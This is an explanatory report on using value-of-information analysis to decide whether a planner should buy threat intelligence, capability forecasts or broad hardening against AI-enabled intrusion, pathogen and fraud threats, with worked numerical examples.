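# The value of threat intelligence and capability forecasts in planning defenses against AI-enabled threats

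## What choice do defense planners face, and what could better information change?

Defense planners can use two kinds of information to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, meaning attacks that artificial intelligence (AI) makes easier, faster or cheaper. Threat intelligence is information about what real attackers are doing or preparing, and capability forecasts are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do and when. Money spent on either can't be spent on protection, so planners need a way to judge what the information is worth. According to decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, information has value for planning only if some possible finding would change what the planner does.

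### Three threats and one budget

The official in charge of emergency preparedness for a mid-sized US state might have one budget for the coming year and three AI-enabled threats to defend against. Intruders might use AI to break into the computers that run water and power systems, someone might use it to help make a pathogen and then release it, and criminals might use it to defraud residents on a large scale. Full protection against all three would cost far more than the budget.

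The evidence about these threats is very uneven, but fraud losses are already being measured. Scammers use AI to produce fake social profiles, cloned voices and identification documents. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related scams separately. It listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or roughly $40,000 per complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The true totals are probably higher, because victims can report AI use only if they notice it.

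Intrusion is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published a joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. PLCs (programmable logic controllers) are small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. The warning describes attackers using AI-written scripts to probe these devices at US sites, apparently to prepare to disrupt them later.

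The official knows least about the pathogen. Language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering one, according to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). That doesn't establish whether anyone will act on the guidance, and there are no complaint statistics to consult.

Planners can compare such different threats by estimating each one's expected loss, which is the sum of the harms from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A likely, moderate harm and an unlikely, enormous one may have about the same expected loss. The official can look up much of the information needed to estimate the loss from fraud, but has to guess at nearly all of it for a pandemic. A planner's estimate of a probability before seeing new evidence is the prior probability, and the revised estimate is the updated probability.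 An official who had thought an attack on the state's water controllers unlikely had reason to raise that estimate in August. For the pathogen, even a slight revision changes the expected loss substantially because the potential harm is so large.

### What the money can buy

One option is broad hardening, which reduces harm whichever threat arrives, through measures such as faster patching, backups or better ventilation. The FBI began a 90-day hardening campaign called Countershift on November 30, 2026. Caputo (2026) reported in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* that all 55 of the bureau's field offices are taking part and that the help is open to Fortune 100 companies, family businesses, utilities, banks and county governments. The campaign covers six areas, including the theft of access keys, malicious code in software updates and impostors who apply for remote jobs. The sixth area,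 working out how to keep operating during an attack, requires the least foresight, because a utility that can run its pumps by hand can do so however the intruder got in. In September, the FBI also advised organizations to give up quarterly updates and patch continuously, in order of risk, as Starks (2026) reported in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*.

Planners often call the broad option resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the US policy research organization RAND, makes a detailed argument for it. Jackson starts from Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident". Perrow held that in systems whose parts interact in complex ways, and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in, some accidents will happen no matter how good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI to cause such accidents as companies and governments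 build it into already complex systems, and adds deliberate misuse as a further risk. Because how bad it will get is unknown, Jackson considers four possible futures, ranging from small incidents that barely reduce the benefits of AI to damage that far exceeds them. Resilience is worth having in all four and is essential for survival in the worst.

Two of Jackson's points apply to the state official's problem. First, most resilience measures work even when no one knows who or what caused an incident. A power company can fall back to manual control before it knows whether a foreign government, a criminal or a faulty AI program took its systems down. Second, many of these measures are useful even if the feared threat never comes. Stronger biosecurity, for example, helps against natural disease even if no one uses AI to make a pathogen. These are good reasons for a planner who distrusts all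 forecasts to buy resilience first.

They do not yet justify spending only on resilience. Jackson gives one worked example, in which a country with 5 percent lower costs from AI incidents eventually overtakes a rival that adopted AI earlier. The curves are hypothetical, and they compare a more resilient country with a less resilient one. Neither country can instead spend the same money on finding out which of the four futures is coming.

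Planners can also easily overestimate how many threats a broad measure covers. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) treats resilience as always relative to a given threat. Faster patching can help keep intruders out of a water company's network but does nothing against an airborne virus, where better ventilation would help. Stricter identity checks may help against both intruders and fraudsters. An official who spends the whole budget on general protection therefore still has to choose among general protections, which requires some view of which threats are likely.

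The second option is a tailored defense, which works well against the one threat it was built for but is of little use against others. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which began in 2024, is an example from fraud prevention. Its staff identify people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and warn them. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the operation has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or about $60,000 a person. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what the victims would otherwise have lost. Even so, it suggests how much a defense can achieve when its designers know exactly what to look for. But the operation doesn't help victims of other kinds of fraud, such as a grandparent who wires money to a scammer using a cloned voice.

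The best-known tailored defense against the pathogen is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among measures against AI-enabled biological risks. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) adds others, including filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, which are AI models that help design proteins and other molecules.

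The official can also spend money on learning which threats are coming. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on RAND exercises about how the US government might handle a crisis involving advanced AI. Their proposals include monitoring how AI capabilities spread, better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Some of this protects people directly, since health officials who spot an outbreak early can contain it sooner. But much of it, such as tracking who holds a dangerous capability, protects people only if someone acts on the information.

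### What a planner can learn

A planner who goes looking for information will find tests, predictions and reports from the field, and they answer different questions.

A capability evaluation tests what an existing AI system can do. In one such test, which Jones (2026) described in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, Anthropic's model Claude helped develop attack strategies against the kinds of controllers that water utilities use. Sabin (2026) covered further research from October in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. A capability forecast uses results like these to estimate what models will be able to do to a controller next year, and at what cost.

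To judge whether anyone will attack, the official also needs a threat forecast, which is a prediction that someone will use a capability to cause a given harm. It depends on capability, but also on whether anyone intends the harm, whether they can get the AI system and whatever else they need, and how well the target defends itself. A capability forecast can be correct even if the attack never happens because the people who could carry it out do not want to or the defenses hold.

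Attackers do not need the most advanced capabilities, and threat intelligence can show planners this because it starts from what attackers actually do. The attackers that NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA described in August used commercial scanning services to find controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. They had AI write scripts from public information, disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, and exploited known flaws and default passwords. AI made the work faster and lowered the skill it required, but the weaknesses were old. A planner who followed only the frontier of AI capability could easily have overlooked them.

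The advisory also shows how threat intelligence can overlap with threat forecasting. The agencies judged that the activity was likely meant to prepare for operational effects on critical infrastructure, which is a statement about intent. They then warned of a "high-probability attack scenario" for poorly protected sites, but gave no numerical probability or date. Official warnings often omit these, so a planner who wants to calculate an expected loss has to supply both.

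### When a finding changes the plan

An accurate advisory can change decisions at one water utility and not at another. Suppose two utilities read the August advisory on the same morning. The first has Siemens controllers that are reachable from the internet and had scheduled its next round of patches for spring. It installs the patches that week and blocks the network port through which outsiders can reach the devices. The second took its controllers off the internet two years ago, patches them promptly and already watches for odd traffic, so it changes nothing.

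The value of information is the expected improvement in outcomes from choosing after learning something instead of before, and decision analysts have formulas for calculating it. A planner has to decide whether to pay for a study before seeing the result, and so has to consider what each possible result would lead to. The study has some value if one plausible result would lead the planner to move money from fraud prevention to the public health laboratory, even if the actual result confirms the existing plan. If the planner would fund the same patching program whatever the study found, it has no value for this decision, however good the research.

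A finding's value to a planner depends more on whether it could change a decision than on how surprising it is. A report that tripled the estimated probability of a pathogen attack would be alarming, but it would change nothing in a state where the responsible official had no further biological defenses to buy and no way to reach anyone who did. A small revision can matter more if two options were nearly equal and it changes which one is better. Before commissioning any analysis, the official would do well to write down which findings would lead them to move money, and where it would go.

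### Mixed purchases and divided buyers

In practice planners rarely have to pick a single option. The August advisory recommends general measures (take an inventory, patch, restrict access, monitor) along with settings for one manufacturer's product line, and urges owners of other makes to apply whatever fits. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July 2026, combines information with hardening by sharing and patching software flaws discovered with AI (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all before any crisis. Even Jackson, who argues for resilience, wants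 a channel for the public to report AI misbehavior. The options still compete for each additional dollar, so officials have to decide how much to spend on each and when.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 after a series of cyberattacks on water facilities, would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031. Operators of critical infrastructure would get free access to advanced AI models and technical help to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, with priority for small, rural and publicly owned operators. Congress would still have to appropriate the funds, as Starks (2026) notes in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*. The bill would partly fund information about defenders' weaknesses rather than attackers' plans, and an operator can usually act on a list of its own unpatched machines the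 same day.

Governments are only one kind of buyer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for companies, governments and others to work on resilience simultaneously. In October, for example, Anthropic announced a program that combines its models, engineers and threat research with security firms' expertise to protect infrastructure and open-source software (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*). Infrastructure operators decide what to patch, replace or disconnect. Philanthropic funders seldom run systems that attackers would target, but they can pay for studies, forecasts and pilot projects that no agency has in its budget.

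The same finding is more useful to some planners than to others because they control different decisions. An AI company that learns its model can help attack a controller can restrict the model. A water utility can't do that, but it can take the controller offline. Jackson recalls that in the years after the September 11 attacks, scholars feared businesses would do less to protect themselves because damage could still spread to them from a less careful neighbor. A related problem with information is that the organization that pays for a test may have little use for the result, while the utilities that need it most may not have the money to commission one.

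## How is the value of information calculated?

A planner can calculate the value of a forecast before anyone makes it. The planner first finds the best choice available today and its expected loss. The planner then lists the results the forecasters might deliver, finds the best choice after each one, and averages the expected losses of those choices, weighted by the probability of each result. The value of the information is the first expected loss minus this average.

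### Where the method comes from

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this approach at Harvard Business School and published it in 1961 as *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In *The Early Statistical Years*, a conversation with Fienberg (2008), Raiffa recalled that Schlaifer was a classical scholar who knew no statistics when the school asked him to teach it. Schlaifer read the standard works and concluded that they did not address a businessperson's main problem, making decisions under uncertainty. Raiffa's own typical problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown. The purpose of a survey in that case is to help the businessperson place a better order.

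The book describes a decision as four moves. The decision maker chooses what information to gather, if any, and chance determines what it shows. The decision maker then picks an action, and chance reveals the truth. For the state official, this means commissioning a forecast, hearing which threat the forecasters expect, funding a defense and finding out which threat arrives. An analyst solves the problem backward, first finding the best defense after each possible forecast and then working out whether the forecast is worth buying. Because no forecast exists yet, the official has to predict how it might change their opinion. Schlaifer used the term "pre-posterior distribution" for the range of opinions someone might end up with.

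Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" applied the idea to a construction company bidding for a government contract. Howard asked how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its rivals' lowest bid with certainty. The most it should pay is the difference between its expected profit with the clairvoyant's help and without it.

In *A Value for Information*, a CIA article declassified in 1996, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of the interceptors built to shoot such missiles down. The answer would affect which collection systems to buy. *Improving the Value of Analysis for Biosurveillance* applies value-of-information analysis to the US Department of Homeland Security's monitoring of biological threats. Medicine has used the method more, and Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise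 Probabilities*, describes it as a standard tool for setting medical research priorities.

### Three threats and one defense

A simplified version of the state official's problem shows the arithmetic. Exactly one of three threats, A, B or C, will arrive in the coming year, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Whichever arrives will cost 100, in any consistent unit such as millions of dollars, if nobody has prepared for it.

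The official can afford one defense, and all the defenses cost the same. Broad hardening cuts the loss to 50 whichever threat occurs. A tailored defense cuts the loss from the threat it targets to 20 but doesn't reduce the loss from the other two.

| Defense | Loss if A arrives (0.5) | Loss if B arrives (0.3) | Loss if C arrives (0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
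| Broad hardening | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tailored to A | 20 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Tailored to B | 100 | 20 | 100 | 76 |
| Tailored to C | 100 | 100 | 20 | 84 |

The defense tailored to A has an expected loss of 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. Broad hardening has an expected loss of 50, so the official should choose it without further information. The defense against A works much better than broad hardening if A comes, but there is a 50% chance that A does not come and the state takes the full loss of 100.

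If the probability of a threat is p, the defense tailored to it has an expected loss of 100 − 80p, which equals 50 when p is 0.625. So the official should choose a tailored defense only if one threat has a probability above 0.625. At the outset, even A's probability is below that.

### The value of perfect information

Suppose the official could consult Howard's clairvoyant. Whichever threat was coming, the official would build the defense tailored to it and lose only 20. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected loss without the clairvoyant minus the expected loss with one, or 50 − 20 = 30. In symbols:

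EVPI = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s) − Σₛ p(s) minₐ L(a, s)

Here a is an action the planner might take, s is the threat that arrives, p(s) is the probability of that threat, and L(a, s) is the loss when the planner has taken action a and threat s arrives. Σₛ means adding up over all the threats, and minₐ means taking the action with the smallest loss.

The two terms of the formula differ only in the order of the steps. In the first term, the planner works out the average loss for each action and then picks the action with the lowest average, which must serve for every threat. In the second term, the planner learns the threat before picking, so the formula takes the minimum loss for each threat and then averages these minimums. In the example this gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 20. The averaging is still necessary because the planner must decide whether to pay the clairvoyant before hearing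 the answer.

Many analysts work with benefits instead of losses. For example, *Beyond expected values* (Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the best expected outcome under uncertainty from the expected outcome under certainty. Using benefits replaces each minimum with a maximum and reverses the order of subtraction, but gives the same result.

No real forecast can be worth more than perfect information, so the EVPI is the most a forecast can be worth. If a contractor offered to forecast the threat for 35, the official could refuse without asking how accurate the contractor was. Akinlotan and colleagues point out that this makes the EVPI useful even when the available information is far from perfect. The EVPI is also much easier to calculate than the value of a real forecast, because it doesn't require an estimate of the forecast's accuracy.

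The most that information can be worth depends on how well the planner could do without it. The National Academies make this point about tracking and monitoring systems, whose value depends partly on how good decisions already are with existing information. If broad hardening in the example left a loss of 30 instead of 50, the clairvoyant's information would be worth only 10.

Planners often have several unknowns, such as which threat will come and how well each defense will work. The value of learning just one of them exactly is called the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as the maximum expected benefit from further research on that quantity.

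### The value of a fallible forecast

Real forecasters make mistakes. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of an imperfect signal like theirs. The word "sample" comes from statistics, where the signal is usually a survey or a trial. Suppose a team names one of the three threats and is right 70 percent of the time. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to name either of the other two, so each has a 15 percent chance of being named.

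The official first has to work out how much to trust each forecast. In 1,000 years like the coming one, threat A would arrive in 500, B in 300 and C in 200. The forecasters would correctly name A in 350 of the 500 A years, and mistakenly name it in 45 of the B years and 30 of the C years. Of these 425 forecasts of A, 350 would be right, so after hearing one the official should put the probability of A at 350 ÷ 425, or about 0.82. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

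The same count gives 315 forecasts of B, of which 210 are right, and 260 forecasts of C, of which 140 are right. The updated probabilities are 0.67 for B and 0.54 for C. The forecasters are equally good at recognizing all three threats, but C was less likely to begin with, so a larger share of their forecasts of it are false alarms.

The official can now choose a defense for each forecast, using the threshold of 0.625.

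| Threat the forecasters name | How often they name it | Updated probability of that threat | Expected loss if the official tailors | Best choice | Expected loss from best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.425 | 0.82 | 34.1 | Tailor to A | 34.1 |
| B | 0.315 | 0.67 | 46.7 | Tailor to B | 46.7 |
| C | 0.260 | 0.54 | 56.9 | Broad hardening | 50 |

When the forecasters name C, the official should ignore them and harden anyway. The last step is to average the losses in the final column according to how often each forecast occurs, which gives 0.425 × 34.1 + 0.315 × 46.7 + 0.26 × 50 = 42.2. Without the forecast the expected loss was 50, so the EVSI is 7.8. In symbols:

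EVSI = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s) − Σₓ p(x) minₐ Σₛ p(s | x) L(a, s)

The first half is the same as before. In the second half, x is the forecast, p(x) is how often the forecasters give it, and p(s | x) is the updated probability of threat s after the planner hears the forecast. The steps run from right to left. The planner works out the expected loss of each action with the updated probabilities, picks the best action for that forecast, and then averages over the forecasts.

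Forecasts that are right 70% of the time therefore provide only about a quarter of the value of perfect information. Forecasts of A contribute 6.75 of the total value of 7.8, forecasts of B contribute 1.05, and forecasts of C contribute nothing. Yet a forecast of C would probably alarm the official most, because it nearly triples the probability of that threat, from 0.2 to 0.54. An official who acted on every forecast, including those of C, would have an expected loss of 44, which is 1.8 higher than if the official ignored forecasts of C.

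Akinlotan and colleagues work through a similar case from conservation. A manager has 100 frogs at a healthy site and could move 50 of them to a new site, which has a 50 percent chance of harboring a disease. Moving them should increase the total population to 135 if the new site is clean and reduce it to 55 if it is diseased. The average is 95, which is less than 100, so without more information the manager should leave the frogs where they are. A test detects the disease 73 percent of the time when it is present and correctly clears a clean site 94 percent of the time. The test has a 60.5 percent chance of coming back negative, in which case the manager would move the frogs, for an expected gain of 17.2 frogs. After a positive result, the manager would still leave them in place and gain nothing, so the EVSI is 0.605 × 17.2, or 10.4 frogs.

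The EVSI is an average, so it does not show that the manager has a 39.5 percent chance of paying for the test and then following the original plan anyway. Akinlotan and colleagues recommend reporting that probability alongside the EVSI because some decision makers will dislike the prospect of a wasted test. For the state official, the corresponding probability is 26 percent, the chance that the forecasters name C.

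### How accuracy affects the value

If the forecasters are right only half the time, a forecast of A raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.67, just enough to justify tailoring. Forecasts of B and C raise their probabilities to only 0.46 and 0.33, so the official hardens in both cases. The forecasters name A 37.5 percent of the time, and acting on that forecast saves 3.33 on average, so the EVSI is 1.25.

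| Share of forecasts that are right | EVSI | Forecasts worth acting on |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | None |
| 50% | 1.25 | A |
| 60% | 4 | A |
| 70% | 7.8 | A and B |
| 80% | 14 | A, B and C |
| 90% | 22 | A, B and C |
| 100% | 30 | A, B and C |

Below about 45 percent, even a forecast of A leaves its probability under 0.625, and the forecasts are worth nothing. Someone guessing at random among three threats would be right a third of the time. Forecasters can therefore be clearly better than chance and still have nothing to sell to this official. (Forecasters who were right less than one time in seven would become useful again, because the official could all but rule out whatever they named.)

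The value also rises faster as the forecasters improve. Going from 50 to 60 percent accuracy adds 2.75, while going from 80 to 90 percent adds 8. Better forecasters bring a larger benefit each time the official acts on their advice, and they give the official reason to act more often. Forecasts of B become worth acting on at about 66 percent accuracy and forecasts of C at about 77 percent. A funder deciding which of two forecasting teams to improve might do more good by helping the one that is already better.

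These values assume that the official updates correctly, which sometimes means disregarding the forecasters. An official who always built the defense that the 50 percent forecasters recommended would have an expected loss of 60, which is worse than not consulting them at all. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu 2026) gives a driving example of the same mistake. A driver sees a truck in the next lane slow down and moves into the gap, but the truck may have braked because a car hidden behind it is cutting in. The hidden car cuts in 15 percent of the time overall, but 60 percent of the time when the truck brakes. A driver who notices the braking but still reasons from the 15 percent does worse than one who never looked at the truck. Xu proves that observation combined with correct prediction can't do worse on average than no observation, and the EVSI formula covers this case.

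### Comparing information with hardening

Suppose the forecasting program costs 5, in the same units as the losses, and the official has 5 to spend beyond the budget for the main defense. At 70 percent accuracy, the program reduces the expected loss by 7.8, so it is worth 2.8 more than it costs. *Value of Information* (2017) calls this difference the expected net benefit of sampling. At 50 percent accuracy, the program reduces the expected loss by only 1.25 and isn't worth buying.

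Even if the information has a positive net benefit, another use of the same 5 might be better. Suppose spending it on extra hardening would cut the loss under broad hardening from 50 to 46. The official should then compare how much each purchase reduces the expected loss per unit of cost.

| Purchase, each costing 5 | Reduction in expected loss | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that are right 70% of the time | 7.8 | 1.56 |
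| More broad hardening | 4 | 0.80 |
| Forecasts that are right 50% of the time | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The 70 percent forecast is the best purchase and the 50 percent forecast is the worst. The two options tie when the forecasters are right 60 percent of the time, because the EVSI is then exactly 4. The official therefore only needs to know whether the forecasters' accuracy is above or below 60 percent.

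*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, which concerns toxicity tests for chemicals, calculates a similar measure, the return per dollar, by dividing each test's net benefit by its cost. That return is always 1 less than the figure in the last column above, so both measures rank the purchases in the same order. The toxicity framework also counts the cost of delay, which the three-threat example leaves out. If the official had to leave the state undefended while waiting for the forecast, the losses during the wait would have to be subtracted from the 7.8.

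The extra hardening reduces the expected loss by 4 but costs 5, so it doesn't pay for itself either. An official who can return the money should do so if the only other options are hardening and the 50 percent forecast. But agencies often can't move money out of their defense budgets, and in that case the official should buy the hardening. Net benefit determines whether a purchase is worth making, but when the budget is fixed, purchases should be ranked by how much they reduce the expected loss per unit of cost.

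The official also has to recalculate after each purchase. Once the extra hardening is in place, the alternative to tailoring is a loss of 46, so a threat needs a probability of 0.675 to justify a tailored defense. A forecast of B no longer reaches that level, and the value of the 70 percent forecast falls from 7.8 to about 5. Likewise, if the official already has the forecast, the extra hardening reduces the expected loss by only 1.25 instead of 4, because the official relies on hardening less often. Buying both saves about 9 in total, less than the 11.8 obtained by adding the two original figures.

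### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that exactly one threat arrives. If two came in the same year, broad hardening would look better, because it would halve both losses while a tailored defense would do nothing about one of them. The forecast's value also depends on the chance that no threat arrives. Suppose there were only a one-in-ten chance that any of the three threats would arrive, and forecasters could predict which one it would be but not whether it would arrive. Every expected loss in the example would be a tenth as large. The 70 percent forecast would still reduce the loss by almost twice as much as the extra hardening, but it would be worth 0.78, far less than its cost of 5.

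A second assumption is that attackers do not react. If criminals see the state building a defense against A, they may switch to B, and the probabilities that justified the defense no longer hold. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that information can make the expected outcome worse when actions change the odds. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs attacker-defender games in which a defender with a well-informed AI adviser does worse than a defender without one.

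The official also needs to know the probabilities, and reasonable experts may disagree about them for new threats. Iskandar suggests calculating the value of information under every set of probabilities that fits the evidence and reporting the lowest and highest results. If the official considered all three threats equally likely, the 70 percent forecast would be worth 6. If A had a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, it would be worth 9.6. In both cases it is worth more than the extra hardening, as it was with the original probabilities. The 50 percent forecast is worth nothing in the first case and 4 in the second, so at best it is worth the same as the hardening. Disagreement over these probabilities therefore wouldn't change what the official should buy.

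Disagreement about the forecasters' accuracy would matter much more, since the choice changes at 60 percent. It is also harder to resolve, because a team that forecasts rare attacks has few past cases to judge it by.

Iskandar distinguishes this range from the value of information to someone who follows a fixed rule for acting when the probabilities are uncertain. For example, a cautious regulator might always choose the action with the best expected result under the least favorable probabilities. The value of information to that regulator can fall outside the range, so an analyst who reports a single number should state which rule it depends on.

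Comparing expected losses also means treating a certain loss of 50 as equal to an even chance of losing 0 or 100. Many officials would disagree, and the forecast does make the outcome less certain. With broad hardening, the state always loses 50. With the 70 percent forecast, it has a 56 percent chance of losing 20, a 26 percent chance of losing 50 and an 18 percent chance of losing 100, because the official will sometimes build a defense against the wrong threat. The average loss is lower, but an official who could not survive a loss of 100, politically or financially, might reasonably turn down the forecast and harden. Such an official could also buy the forecast but act on it only at some probability above 0.625, which would reduce both the risk and the average saving.

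Finally, the example assumes that the official always acts on the forecast. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) drops this assumption for medical treatments. Its formula uses the share of patients who would receive each treatment before and after a new study, instead of assuming that all of them receive the best one. Improving those shares also costs money. According to *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, Fenwick and colleagues were the first to compare the value of more research with the value of getting people to act on what is already known.

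## When is better information worth little, nothing or less than nothing?

Forecasters who are right 45 percent of the time had an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that the EVSI can't fall below zero for a planner who meets the formula's assumptions. On average, someone who looks at free evidence before choosing will do at least as well as someone who doesn't. Information can still do harm in practice, because real planners and attackers often break the conditions of the proof.

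### Good's theorem

Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Two bettors might each correctly work out a horse's chance of winning, one from a single fact and the other from many. Ayer asked what makes the second probability a better guide. Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper, had reached much the same answer before Good (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

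The proof starts with the action that looks best without the evidence. A planner who looks at the evidence and takes that action anyway has the same expected loss as one who never looked. A planner who instead takes the best action for each result can't do worse, because the original action is always among the options. In symbols:

Σₓ minₐ f(a, x) ≤ minₐ Σₓ f(a, x)

Here f(a, x) is the expected loss from action a after result x, multiplied by the probability of x. The left side is the expected loss with the evidence, and the right side is the expected loss without it. The two sides are equal only if one action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result.

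In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) illustrate the theorem with two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white ones. A coin toss decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. A bettor who doesn't know which urn was chosen should bet, for an expected gain of 1. A bettor who learns the urn first will bet only if it is the black one, for an expected gain of 1.5. Half the time this bettor learns that it is the white one and wins nothing, so the theorem guarantees a better result only on average.

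The theorem requires the evidence to be free, meaning it costs nothing and doesn't change the options or their payoffs. Looking at the evidence must not change the chances of the events at stake. The planner must also update correctly and then choose the action with the best expected result. Bradley and Steele give the example of someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk. Learning the murderer's name costs no money, but it isn't free in Good's sense because it spoils the book.

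### When one source is better for every decision

Good's theorem compares some evidence with none. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed how to compare two sources of evidence. One source is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could imitate the worse source by scrambling some of the better source's reports at random. For example, a planner could turn the 70 percent forecasts into 50 percent forecasts by keeping about 64 percent of them, chosen at random, and replacing each of the others with one of the two remaining threats at random. No planner should therefore prefer the 50 percent forecasts at the same price, whatever their options.

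Blackwell's test can't rank most pairs of sources. Suppose a laboratory can tell the official for certain whether threat C is coming but can't distinguish A from B. Scrambling the laboratory's reports can't reproduce the forecasters' ability to tell A from B, and scrambling the forecasts can't produce certainty about C. Which source is better therefore depends on the decision, and a planner can't choose between them from an overall accuracy score alone. An official who can build any of the defenses gains 6 from the laboratory and 7.8 from the 70 percent forecasters. A health official who can choose only between broad hardening and the defense against C still gains 6 from the laboratory but nothing from the forecasters, whose forecasts of C aren't reliable enough to act on.

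### Why a little information may be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. If more information is eventually useful, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that this result requires the signal to become informative gradually as its quantity increases from zero, and the best response to change gradually with it. Suppose an official can divide a budget between two defenses in any proportion. A weak signal changes the best division only slightly, and a slight change near the best division makes almost no difference to the expected loss.

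When the planner has only a few distinct options, a weak signal may not change the choice. As Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, each action is best across a region of beliefs, and information that leaves the planner inside that region is worthless. The 45 percent forecasters are worth nothing because even a forecast of A leaves the official in the region where broad hardening is best.

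According to Chade and Schlee, buyers therefore won't purchase small quantities of information. They buy none until the price falls far enough and then buy a lot at once. A state that funds a token forecasting effort may get nothing for its money, even if a larger effort would be worth its cost.

The result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far a signal moves beliefs on average, and assumes that the planner gets the most useful signal of each size. On that measure, even the first small amount has value, and later amounts are never worth more than earlier ones. In the three-threat example, an informant might learn nothing in 39 years out of 40 but name the coming threat with certainty in the other one. Measured by the average reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, this informant provides slightly less information than the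 45 percent forecasters, but is worth 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, while the forecasters are worth nothing. A planner with little to spend should therefore prefer sources that are occasionally decisive to those that are always vague.

Whitmeyer also shows that if the planner gets the least useful signal of each size, the first small amount of information is almost always worthless. Real sources fall somewhere between these extremes. Chade and Schlee conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model, though some models avoid them.

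### How good general defense lowers the value of forecasts

Stronger general defenses reduce the value of perfect information and can make a fallible forecast worthless. If broad hardening left a loss of 25 instead of 50, the official would need to be about 94 percent sure of a threat before tailoring defenses to it.

| | Hardening leaves a loss of 50 | Hardening leaves a loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|
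| Probability needed to justify tailoring | 0.625 | 0.9375 |
| Value of perfect information (EVPI) | 30 | 5 |
| Value of forecasts that are right 90% of the time | 22 | 0.4 |
| Value of forecasts that are right 70% of the time | 7.8 | 0 |

The 70 percent forecasts become worthless because even a forecast of A raises its probability only to 0.82. The forecasters would have to be right about 88 percent of the time before the official had a reason to use their forecasts. The state is still better off, because it now expects to lose 25 without any forecast, while with the weaker hardening it would expect to lose 28 even with the 90 percent forecasters. But an agency that signs a long forecasting contract just before a major improvement in its general defenses may pay for reports it can't use. Forecasts keep more of their value for threats that the general defenses don't reach, such as a pathogen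 in a state that has spent its money on patching.

Learning which threat is coming is also worth nothing if all of them are certain to come. Broad hardening would then reduce the total loss from 300 to 150, while a defense tailored to any one threat would reduce it only to 220. The official should harden, and knowing the identities of all three threats would not change that choice. Even if only two threats arrived, hardening would leave a loss of 100 and the best tailored defense would leave 120. In this example, knowing a threat's identity is useful only when that threat comes alone. A planner who expects several AI-enabled threats at once would do better to ask when each will arrive or how severe it will be, if the answers could change the order or size of the purchases.

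### Attackers who respond

One condition of Good's theorem fails when attackers see a defense and switch to another threat. Suppose the clairvoyant names the coming threat, the official openly builds the matching defense, and the attackers notice and switch with probability w. The expected loss is then 20 + 80w, which equals 50, the loss under broad hardening, when w is 0.375. If attackers switch half the time, the expected loss is 60, so the official would have done better to harden broadly without asking the clairvoyant.

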